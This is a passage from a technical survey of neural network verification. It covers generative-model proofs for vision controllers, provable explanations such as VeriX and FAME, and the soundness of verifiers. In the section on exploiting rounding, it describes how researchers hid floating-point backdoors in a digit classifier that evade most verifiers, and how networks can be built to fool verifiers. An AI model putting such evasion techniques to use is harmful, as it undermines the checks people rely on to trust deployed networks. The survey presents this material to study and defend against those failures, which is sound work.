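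A neural network can learn to turn a few physical quantities into an image, which no formula can do for many real scenes. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using images of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generator to produce such an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two extra numbers, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

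They divided position and heading into 128 intervals each. For each of the 16,384 cells, they computed the range of steering angles over all values of the extra numbers, then used it to find the cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds.

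The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. One generator that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained had learned to draw only the stretches between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images with dashes. To measure how much a generator leaves out, they used a verifier to find the closest image it can produce to each training image, and they chose the generator with the smaller distances. However, all the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator, so this measure cannot show whether a generator leaves out conditions missing from those images, such as rain.

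A counterexample is also weaker evidence that the controller would fail in practice. The controller does make the wrong decision on the generated image, but a camera might never produce that image.

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) objects that such a proof gives no guarantee for the physical world, because the generator's extra numbers have no physical meaning. For example, the range used for the taxiing controller, −0.8 to 0.8, doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or light. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids the problem by generating the image from the physical state alone. This further reduces the number of inputs, but the proof then covers only one image per state.

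In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the variation but tie it to physical quantities such as lighting, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions. They tested their approach on an emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) had partly verified in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. For the greyscale version, Cai and colleagues' generator turns the distance to an obstacle and four random numbers into a 32 by 32 pixel image. Their method left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. Akinwande and colleagues used the same generator and decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe case in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of GPU time.

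Akinwande and colleagues' own image model mattered most for the colour version, for which nobody had reported results. It has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier generator, yet it reproduced unseen frames more accurately, scoring 0.82 against 0.49 on a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. In 550 hours of GPU time, the verifier decided 8,175 of the 10,000 combinations, and nearly all of the others were still to be analysed. To get this far, they replaced the controller's distance estimator with a simpler one. The released estimator was more than twice as accurate but much harder to verify.

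They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera, and they tested it only on simulated frames. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this gap statistically. It builds a probabilistic model of the whole system, checks on data that the model covers the real system's behaviour, computes a lower bound on the chance of staying safe, and tests whether the model still fits in a new environment. In two case studies, the model covered all the observed trajectories, but it was very conservative: only about a fifth of the transitions possible in either the model or the real system were possible in both. The resulting probability of safety is weaker than a proof for every input, but it includes some evidence about the world outside the generator.

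### Sentence embeddings

Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, so verifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. In the competition benchmark safeNLP, a sentence classifier takes 30 such numbers as input. This table compares safeNLP with other benchmarks that have few varying inputs.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Network parameters | Average time limit per problem |
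|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (approximating a controller) | 4 | 203,000 | 15 minutes |
| cGAN (image generator followed by a second network) | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 17 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 2 minutes |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds |

The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, so the limits only roughly indicate difficulty. Still, safeNLP has the most inputs and the shortest limit, probably because its network is so small. A generator, by contrast, reduces the number of inputs but adds its own layers to the network that the verifier has to bound.

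A proof for a box of embeddings covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence. It does not cover rewordings whose embeddings lie outside the box, even if the meaning is unchanged. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen suggest building the box from the rewordings themselves. For each word, they take the smallest box that contains its embedding and those of its listed replacements, and they let the attacker replace up to k words. If the system embeds each word separately, the guarantee covers every combination of up to k listed replacements by construction. It does not cover unlisted synonyms or changes in word order.

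### Projecting data onto a subspace

Data with many dimensions often vary mainly in a few directions, which principal component analysis can find. Projecting an input onto these directions replaces it with the nearest point in the space they span. A verifier can then vary one coordinate per direction. The proof's coverage depends on whether the system in use also projects its inputs.

Suppose the training data for the example network lie close to the line x1 = x2. Projecting an input onto this line replaces both numbers with their average. The margin on the line never falls below c, so with c = 1.7 the proof succeeds. If the deployed system projects every input before classifying it, the proof covers the whole square. The earlier counterexample (0.5, −1) becomes (−0.25, −0.25), where the margin is 1.7. However, adding the projection produces a different classifier, which cannot distinguish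 between inputs with the same average.

If the deployed system doesn't project its inputs, the proof covers only points on the line. A Lipschitz constant K can extend the proof to nearby points. For the example network, K = 3, so an input at distance r from the line has a margin of at least 1.7 − 3r. If the two inputs never differ by more than 0.4, r is at most 0.2 and the margin is at least 1.1. For the whole square, r can be as large as 1, and the resulting bound of −1.3 doesn't show that the margin is positive.

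Developers can measure how far their existing data lie from the subspace, but an attacker can choose inputs that lie farther away. The extended proof is therefore more useful against natural variation than against deliberate attacks, unless the system rejects inputs that lie too far from the subspace.

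## Using a verifier to find which inputs matter

In dimension reduction, someone chooses which dimensions to hold fixed, and the verifier then proves a property of the rest. Researchers can also use a verifier to find which dimensions must keep their values for the class to stay the same. They use the resulting set, which comes with a proof that a ranking heuristic doesn't provide, as an explanation of the network's decision.

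### Sufficient sets

A set S of input dimensions is sufficient if fixing them at their original values guarantees the class, whatever the other dimensions do within the perturbation region:

for all x′ in the region with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S, class(x′) = class(x).

Fixing every dimension leaves nothing to vary, so the set of all dimensions is always sufficient, and an explanation is informative only if it is small. If the network is locally robust at a given radius, the empty set is sufficient and there is nothing to explain.

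A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one dimension would break the guarantee. It is a minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer dimensions. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) gives an example with three inputs. Fixing x2 and x3 together is sufficient, but fixing either one alone is not, so {x2, x3} is minimal. Fixing x1 alone is also sufficient, so {x1} is a minimum. A verifier can find a minimal set with one query per dimension. Finding a minimum may require comparing exponentially many minimal sets, so most tools don't search for one.

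Faster methods choose important pixels by sampling, without proving that those pixels are sufficient, and usually they are not. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked two such methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. The pixels that Anchors chose were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. SIS did worse on all three. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the provable method took between two minutes and nearly three hours.

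### One pass through the dimensions

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute a minimal set as follows:

1. Rank the dimensions from least to most influential, using a quick estimate.
2. Take the next dimension and ask a verifier whether the class can change when this dimension varies together with all those freed so far.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the dimension. Otherwise, keep it fixed.
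4. Repeat until no dimensions are left. The fixed ones form the explanation.

VeriX starts with the least influential dimensions, unlike an attack, which starts with the most influential. This order is meant to free as many dimensions as possible before a counterexample appears. If the verifier is complete, one pass is enough, because freeing more dimensions only enlarges the region, so a counterexample that kept a dimension fixed remains valid. Each fixed dimension therefore comes with an example of how changing it, along with the free ones, alters the class.

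On the example network with c = 1.7, either input can vary alone without changing the class, but varying both can change it. If VeriX visits x1 first, it frees x1 and has to keep x2, so the explanation is {x2}. If it visits x2 first, the explanation is {x1}. Both explanations are valid and equally small, so which one VeriX returns depends only on the order in which it visits the inputs.

VeriX ranks pixels by changing each one separately and recording how much the network's confidence falls. It sets pixels to zero in images of traffic signs but inverts them in images of digits, because most background pixels in the digit images are already zero. The table compares this sensitivity order with a random one, at a radius of 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs.

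| Images | Order | Pixels in the explanation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (784 pixels) | Sensitivity | 180.6 | 175 |
| Digits | Random | 294.2 | 157 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | Sensitivity | 357.0 | 854 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 383.5 | 814 |

The sensitivity order made the explanations 39% smaller on digits but only 7% smaller on signs. Finding them took 11% longer on digits and 5% longer on signs, probably because queries become harder as more pixels vary. Wu, Wu and Barrett also tried 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation.

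A person would overlook some of the fixed pixels. The explanation of a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels, because making them white could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

VeriX also keeps a dimension fixed when the verifier returns "unknown". The set of fixed dimensions is then still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. Replacing the complete verifier with DeepPoly bounds increased the average explanation of a digit from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels and cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. On traffic signs, where the radius was much smaller, the average size rose only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels.

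### A better order and fewer queries

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that changes both the ranking and the search. VeriX+ ranks dimensions by letting one at a time vary within the radius and computing a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It visits the dimensions with the highest bounds first. The older ranking set each pixel to zero or inverted it, so it did not depend on the radius.

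The search then tries to free half of the remaining dimensions with a single query. If that fails, it halves the batch and tries again. One proof may free hundreds of pixels this way, and the explanation doesn't change because the order stays the same. If nearly every pixel has to stay fixed, the failed batch queries make the search slower than checking the pixels one by one.

The table gives averages for three convolutional networks. The batch times also include a smaller improvement from checking the most likely rival class first.

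| Images | Pixels, old order | Pixels, bound order | Time one by one, old order (s) | Time in batches, old order (s) | Time in batches, bound order (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 | 46 | 42 |
| Traffic signs | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 | 394 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 | 448 | 371 |

Batching accounts for most of the time saved, and the new order accounts for all of the reduction in explanation size. The order made little difference on digits. Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that the explanations for digits were already close to the minimum size.

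They also found that a large explanation can be a sign of an unfamiliar input or a wrong answer. When they gave a digit classifier photographs and traffic signs, a photograph had a larger explanation than a digit 93% of the time, and a traffic sign 98% of the time. The network's confidence was less effective at separating digits from the other images. Explanation size and confidence together identified wrong answers with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, in samples where half the answers were wrong. However, computing an explanation takes far longer than reading the confidence.

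### Reducing the cost

Provable explanations are slow to compute. At a radius of 3%, the original VeriX took an average of 83 minutes per digit on a convolutional network and 3.6 hours per traffic sign. A single check took less than two seconds on average, but each pixel could need a separate check for every rival class.

Bassan and colleagues make each query easier with the same kind of abstraction and refinement that others use to verify robustness. They merge neurons to get a smaller network that outputs a range containing the original output, so a set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a counterexample holds for the smaller network but not for the original, the method splits some merged neurons and repeats the query.

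In one example, a network with three inputs chooses class 2. With only the third input fixed, the merged network gives class 1 a score between 4 and 28 and class 2 a score between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the query fails. After one split, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third input alone is sufficient.

The method reaches the same explanation as a pass on the original network, but it took 41% less time on digits, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on traffic signs. It also gave smaller explanations when time was limited, averaging 204 pixels per digit after 100 seconds, compared with 409 for the ordinary method.

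Freeing many dimensions at once also saves time, but checking each one separately does not show that they can be freed together. On the example network, each input passes its own check, yet freeing both allows a counterexample. FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, instead adds up the dimensions' contributions to a linear bound. If the lower bound on the margin is m at the original input, and freeing dimension i can reduce it by at most dᵢ, then FAME can free any set of dimensions whose reductions add up to less than m.

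For c = 1.7, DeepPoly's slope rule gives the bound −x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.2 on the whole square. The budget is 0.2, but x1 can use 1 and x2 can use 0.5, so FAME can free neither. FAME therefore also computes bounds for smaller regions where only a limited number of dimensions may change. If only one may change, the two sums range from −2 to 2 instead of −3 to 3, and the bound becomes −x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.7. FAME can now free x2, which leaves a budget of 0.2. This is too little to free x1 as well, so the explanation is {x1}.

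When there are several rival classes, each has its own budget, and finding the largest set of dimensions to free is a hard packing problem. FAME uses a greedy rule instead. At each step, it looks at the largest share of any budget that each dimension would use, and picks the dimension for which that share is smallest. In a single round, this was 9 to 12 times faster than exact optimisation, and the explanations were fewer than nine pixels larger on average. After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds and repeats the selection. Finally, it tests the remaining dimensions with CROWN.

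Boumazouza and colleagues object that methods such as VeriX need information about which features matter before they start, though the explanation is supposed to provide it. FAME also ranks the dimensions, but it computes the ranking from the bounds and updates it every round. The next table compares FAME with VeriX+. The last column shows the results of running VeriX+ on FAME's output, using a complete verifier to try to free more pixels. The sizes can't be compared with those in the previous table because the experiments were separate.

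| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

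FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its bounds, but they can still be smaller than a truly minimal set that VeriX+ found by checking the inputs in a different order.

Very large networks pose a different problem, because most queries time out. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes tests on networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and a limit of 60 seconds per query. The standard procedure ran for hours per image without finding a single counterexample, so every pixel in the explanation was there only because its query timed out. The paper's method, FaVeX, labels such pixels "unknown" and lets them vary in later queries. This enlarges the region each query searches and makes counterexamples easier to find.

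In a small example with nine inputs from breast cancer data, the standard procedure keeps x6, x7 and x9, the last two because the verifier timed out. FaVeX finds counterexamples involving x6, x8 and x9 and leaves only x7 unknown. Its explanation has four inputs instead of three, and the guarantee requires fixing all four, but FaVeX separates the three inputs known to matter from the one that might not.

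### Several answers for one decision

A more basic objection is that the same decision can have several minimal explanations, each a different subset of the inputs, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates this by showing a minimal and a minimum explanation side by side. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest preferring the smaller explanation, using size as a rough guide to trustworthiness.

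This does not help on the example network, where {x1} and {x2} are the same size. The explanation {x2} shows only that x1 cannot change the class while x2 stays fixed, not that x1 is irrelevant. A firmer conclusion is possible when changing one dimension alone can change the class, because every sufficient set must then include that dimension. Neither input of the example network can change the class on its own.

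Explanations also hold only for the chosen region. For one handwritten 0, a radius of 1% lets every pixel vary, so the explanation is empty. As the radius grows, more pixels have to stay fixed. Wu, Wu and Barrett colour each pixel according to the radius at which it becomes free, so that users can see how the choice of radius affects the explanation. Earlier methods avoided choosing a radius by letting the free dimensions take any value. That gives a stronger guarantee, but it covers inputs that would never occur, and the explanations can become too large to be useful.

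### Scores from verified bounds

A sufficient set divides the dimensions into two groups but does not rank them within each group. EVA, introduced by Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, uses verified bounds to compute a score for each group of pixels. It starts with the adversarial overlap, which is the highest upper bound on any rival's score minus the lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the overlap is negative, no counterexample exists. The importance of a group u is

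overlap when everything varies − overlap when everything except u varies.

With exact bounds on the margin, the example network with c = 1.7 has an overlap of 0.3. Fixing x1 reduces it to −0.7 and fixing x2 reduces it to −1.7, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 2. Either input is a sufficient explanation by itself, but fixing x2 leaves a larger margin.

Loose bounds can distort the scores, because the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound on the group's true effect. Fel and colleagues measured this on 500 images of digits, each divided into a 12 by 12 grid. They replaced the highest-scoring cells first and recorded how fast the network's score for the class fell. A lower result means a better ranking. EVA's result was 0.148 with interval bounds, 0.115 with backward bound propagation, and 0.089 with a combination of bounding methods. The best of the other ranking methods, which averages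 gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.185.

EVA's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where another method did better on a test that adds pixels back instead of removing them. For the larger ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges in the second-to-last layer by sampling, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Counterexamples from a model checker

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) looks for sensitive inputs by collecting counterexamples, which are patterns of input noise that cause errors. It uses a model checker, a program that describes a system as a set of states and searches for one that violates a property. The network has 20 hidden neurons and distinguishes two types of leukaemia from the activity of five genes. The noise changes each input by a whole-number percentage of its value. The method starts with a wide noise range and narrows it until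 the model checker proves that no counterexample remains. It also records each counterexample and excludes it from later searches, so that each search produces a new one.

Noise of up to 11% in either direction did not change the network's answer for any correctly classified test sample. At higher noise levels, none of the counterexamples had positive noise at input i5, while more had positive than negative noise at input i2. Naseer and colleagues suggest using such results to decide which measurements need the most precise equipment.

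The evidence about individual inputs is weaker than the proof of tolerance because the search for counterexamples was not exhaustive, so one with positive noise at i5 may still exist. The 11% result covers only whole percentages of noise, whereas a proof over a continuous box would also cover the values between them.

### What a robustness proof relies on

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, test which of a network's learned features a robustness proof needs. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the verifier computes a range [l, u], which they call a proof feature. To test whether the proof needs a feature, they set the neuron's outgoing weights to zero and check whether the verifier can still prove robustness.

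A layer of n neurons has 2^n subsets, so they rank the neurons by

priority = |w| · max(|l|, |u|),

where w is the neuron's weight in the margin. This is the most that removing the neuron can change the bound. A neuron with weight 2 and range 0 to 3 has priority 6, while one with weight −1 and range 0 to 1 has priority 1, so the method tries to remove the second one first. The number of verifier calls grows only with the logarithm of n. The remaining features are enough for a proof but may not be the smallest such set. Removing a neuron also changes the network, so the result is not a sufficient set of input dimensions for the original one.

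Banerjee and colleagues then visualised the input patterns behind the remaining features, for networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Proofs for ordinary networks relied on patterns unrelated to the object in the image. Training on adversarial examples removed some of these patterns, while training for provable robustness removed all of them and some meaningful ones too. Proofs for networks trained with both methods relied mostly on patterns people could recognise. The results did not depend on which verifier produced the proof. Deciding whether a pattern is meaningful takes human judgement.

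## When a verifier's answer is wrong

A sound method never proves a false property, but the program that implements it may contain a bug. The network may also behave differently from the formula in the proof, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of nearly every operation. In either case, a verifier can return "proved" for a network that has a counterexample.

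### Software bugs

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) traced several false proofs to a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The bug was in average pooling, where a layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library treated the window as always moving by its own width, so it returned invalid bounds, without warning, for networks with a different step. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two verifiers shared the library, they often gave the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

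Other errors come from external solvers. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues found more false proofs by the same version of Marabou. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

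### How rounding can flip a margin

Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Just above 2, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000024 apart. Suppose the example network has c = 2.00000001. Its lowest margin is 0.00000001, so an exact verifier correctly returns "proved". But single precision rounds c to 2, so the margin at (0.5, −1) becomes exactly zero, which violates the property.

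Larger numbers lead to larger rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1. Single precision has no number between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^24 has no effect and the computed result is 0. If a margin is this sum minus 0.5, its exact value is 0.5, but a single-precision network computes −0.5.

The order of the additions also matters. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the hardware and software, and with parallel processing it may vary from run to run.

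A verifier also rounds its own calculations. It can keep this from making its answer wrong by using exact fractions, or by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Exact fractions don't account for rounding in the deployed network, and rounding the bounds outwards is guaranteed to do so only if the verifier uses the right precision and a suitable order of additions, such as the fixed order the network follows.

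### Inputs and networks that exploit rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs to an ordinary trained network that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

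Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a digit classifier. Each backdoor makes the network misclassify nearly every image, but only on computers that add numbers in a certain way. One of them relies on a sum of 512 ones, a huge number and the negative of that number. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with the huge number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. A verifier that adds from left to right computes bounds that contain 512 but not 0, so it misses the backdoor.

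The order-based backdoors were tested in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Ten verifier configurations were then run on the networks.

| Trigger | Environments in which it fired | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whenever the precision matched | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
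| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With one library on a graphics processor, the first order-based backdoor cut accuracy to 0.11% when the network classified one image at a time, but accuracy was 98.11% with ten at a time. The hardest trigger never activated in these tests, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard.

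All these backdoors require an attacker who controls the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested ordinary networks, using a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, which overestimates how quickly the margin can fall, so one might expect the overestimate to absorb any rounding errors.

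Murray found counterexamples to the certificates of three ordinary image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around the certified test images found no counterexamples at the standard L2 radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The change hardly affects the network in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, cancelling such large values leaves rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found a counterexample with ordinary pixel values. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search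 was not exhaustive.

### Verifying the network as deployed

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant and adds a separate allowance for rounding. In the example network with c = 2.3, the Lipschitz constant is 3, so at radius 0.7 the margin can fall by at most 2.1, which leaves at least 0.2. The new certifier approves the input only if it can also show that rounding reduces the margin by less than 0.2 everywhere in the region.

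Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding in the deployed network. The table gives certified accuracy, first for exact arithmetic and then for single precision. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Murray: exact | Murray: single precision | GPUPoly: exact | GPUPoly: single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
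| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, by class | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The comparison favours GPUPoly because its regions were boxes that fit inside Murray's L2 balls, and because the version in the table underestimates its rounding errors. Murray's figures use measurements from a double-precision run to tighten the allowance for rounding error. Without those measurements, Murray's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops to 16.96%. In double precision, neither method lost any certificates.

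The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, but it certified no inputs for the deliberately altered networks. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its theory does not cover operations that some hardware fuses. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

Most leading tools do not account for rounding errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT uses rounded interval arithmetic to protect its own calculations from these errors. Its developers claimed soundness under rounding in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Their 2026 description limits the claim to CPUs rather than GPUs.

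### Problems with known answers

Competition organisers usually do not know the true answers, so they rely on disagreements between tools to expose false proofs. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it.

The 2026 results for vision transformers show the limits of this approach. ACT, an open-source verifier, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Marabou's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023 was unsound. ACT's extra proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

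The SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this problem by turning logical formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution, so half of the networks have a counterexample. Developers can therefore recognise a false proof even if no tool finds the counterexample.

SoundnessBench plants counterexamples during training. Zhou and colleagues chose a random point near a corner of each perturbation region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks elsewhere in the region. They kept a planted counterexample only if PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and a second, combined attack both failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. They also included problems without planted counterexamples, so developers could not assume every "unsat" answer was wrong.

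The original tests exposed the pooling bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both using neuron splitting, each wrongly claimed to have proved all ten problems with hidden counterexamples on two pooling networks. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims in 30 problems on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, but neither could run on the vision transformers.

The 2026 competition included a smaller version of SoundnessBench. SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found no counterexamples in it, but α,β-CROWN found 45, so the stronger tools can now find many counterexamples that a basic attack misses.

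### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report the following counts for the main track. The counts include both incorrect answers and claims of a counterexample without providing a valid one.

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
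| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v, had no recorded errors. Vibecheck's developers had an AI coding tool write the program over two months. A clean record does not rule out bugs, especially for tools that entered fewer benchmarks.

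The counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, although false proofs are far more dangerous. Agate's total probably consists mostly of faulty counterexamples. Its developer says that a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and that the bug has since been fixed. The results fit this explanation, since Agate received no credit for any counterexample, and its 661 errors on safeNLP almost match the 662 problems there for which other tools found valid ones.

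The scoring makes errors expensive. One incorrect result costs 150 points, which cancels out 15 correct answers.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the limits in a specification, but this tolerance could make a true property false. In the example network with c = 2.0001, the lowest margin in the square is 0.0001. If the tolerance let x2 go as low as −1.0001, the margin could reach −0.0001. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample outside the square.

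In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the network software and sorted the results as follows:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "unsat" loses points.
- If the output violates the property only after allowing a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool receives full points, but tools that answered "unsat" do not lose any.
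- If the output fails even with this tolerance, the counterexample is invalid.

The tolerance leaves some close cases undecided. With c = 2.00005, the example network is robust and its lowest margin is 0.00005, but a tool gets full points whether it proves the property or submits (0.5, −1) as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact test depends on rounding in the reference software. Using a fixed version of that software makes the verdict reproducible, but a different implementation could give another verdict on the same input.

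### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but an "unsat" answer from branch and bound may depend on thousands of subproblems. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate that a smaller and simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the main parts of a certificate as a copy of the search tree and, for each leaf, a list of weights that proves the leaf contains no counterexample.

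The weights rely on the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear constraints. If a set of constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0.3 ≤ 0. In the example network with c = 2.3, let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two neurons. A counterexample would need y1 − y2 + 2.3 ≤ 0. Splitting the second neuron gives two leaves:

- **Off:** y2 = 0 and y1 ≥ 0. Adding these to the first constraint, each with weight 1, gives 2.3 ≤ 0.
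- **On:** y2 = 2·x1 − x2 and y1 ≥ 2·x1 + x2. Adding these, each with weight 1, gives 2·x2 + 2.3 ≤ 0. Adding x2 ≥ −1 with weight 2 gives 0.3 ≤ 0.

The certificate records the split and the weights. The checker confirms that the leaves cover both states of the neuron, that no inequality has a negative weight, and that each sum is a contradiction. It does not have to run a search or solve a linear program. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one set of weights grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

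Verifiers also tighten bounds during the search, and the certificate has to justify each new bound it uses. For example, once weights prove that 2·x1 − x2 is at most 3, the checker can use a separate rule for ReLU to conclude that y2 is at most 3. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that the proof tree stores the original bound, the weights that prove it and the new bound.

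*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou and tested them on 113 queries with "unsat" answers. Only 77 leaves across all the proof trees failed the check, because their certificates were faulty, but Marabou's final answers were correct. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate would not expose a bug in the simplification.

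The main drawback is proof size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The early ACAS Xu proofs that needed about 37,000 splits per network would each require about 37,000 sets of weights.

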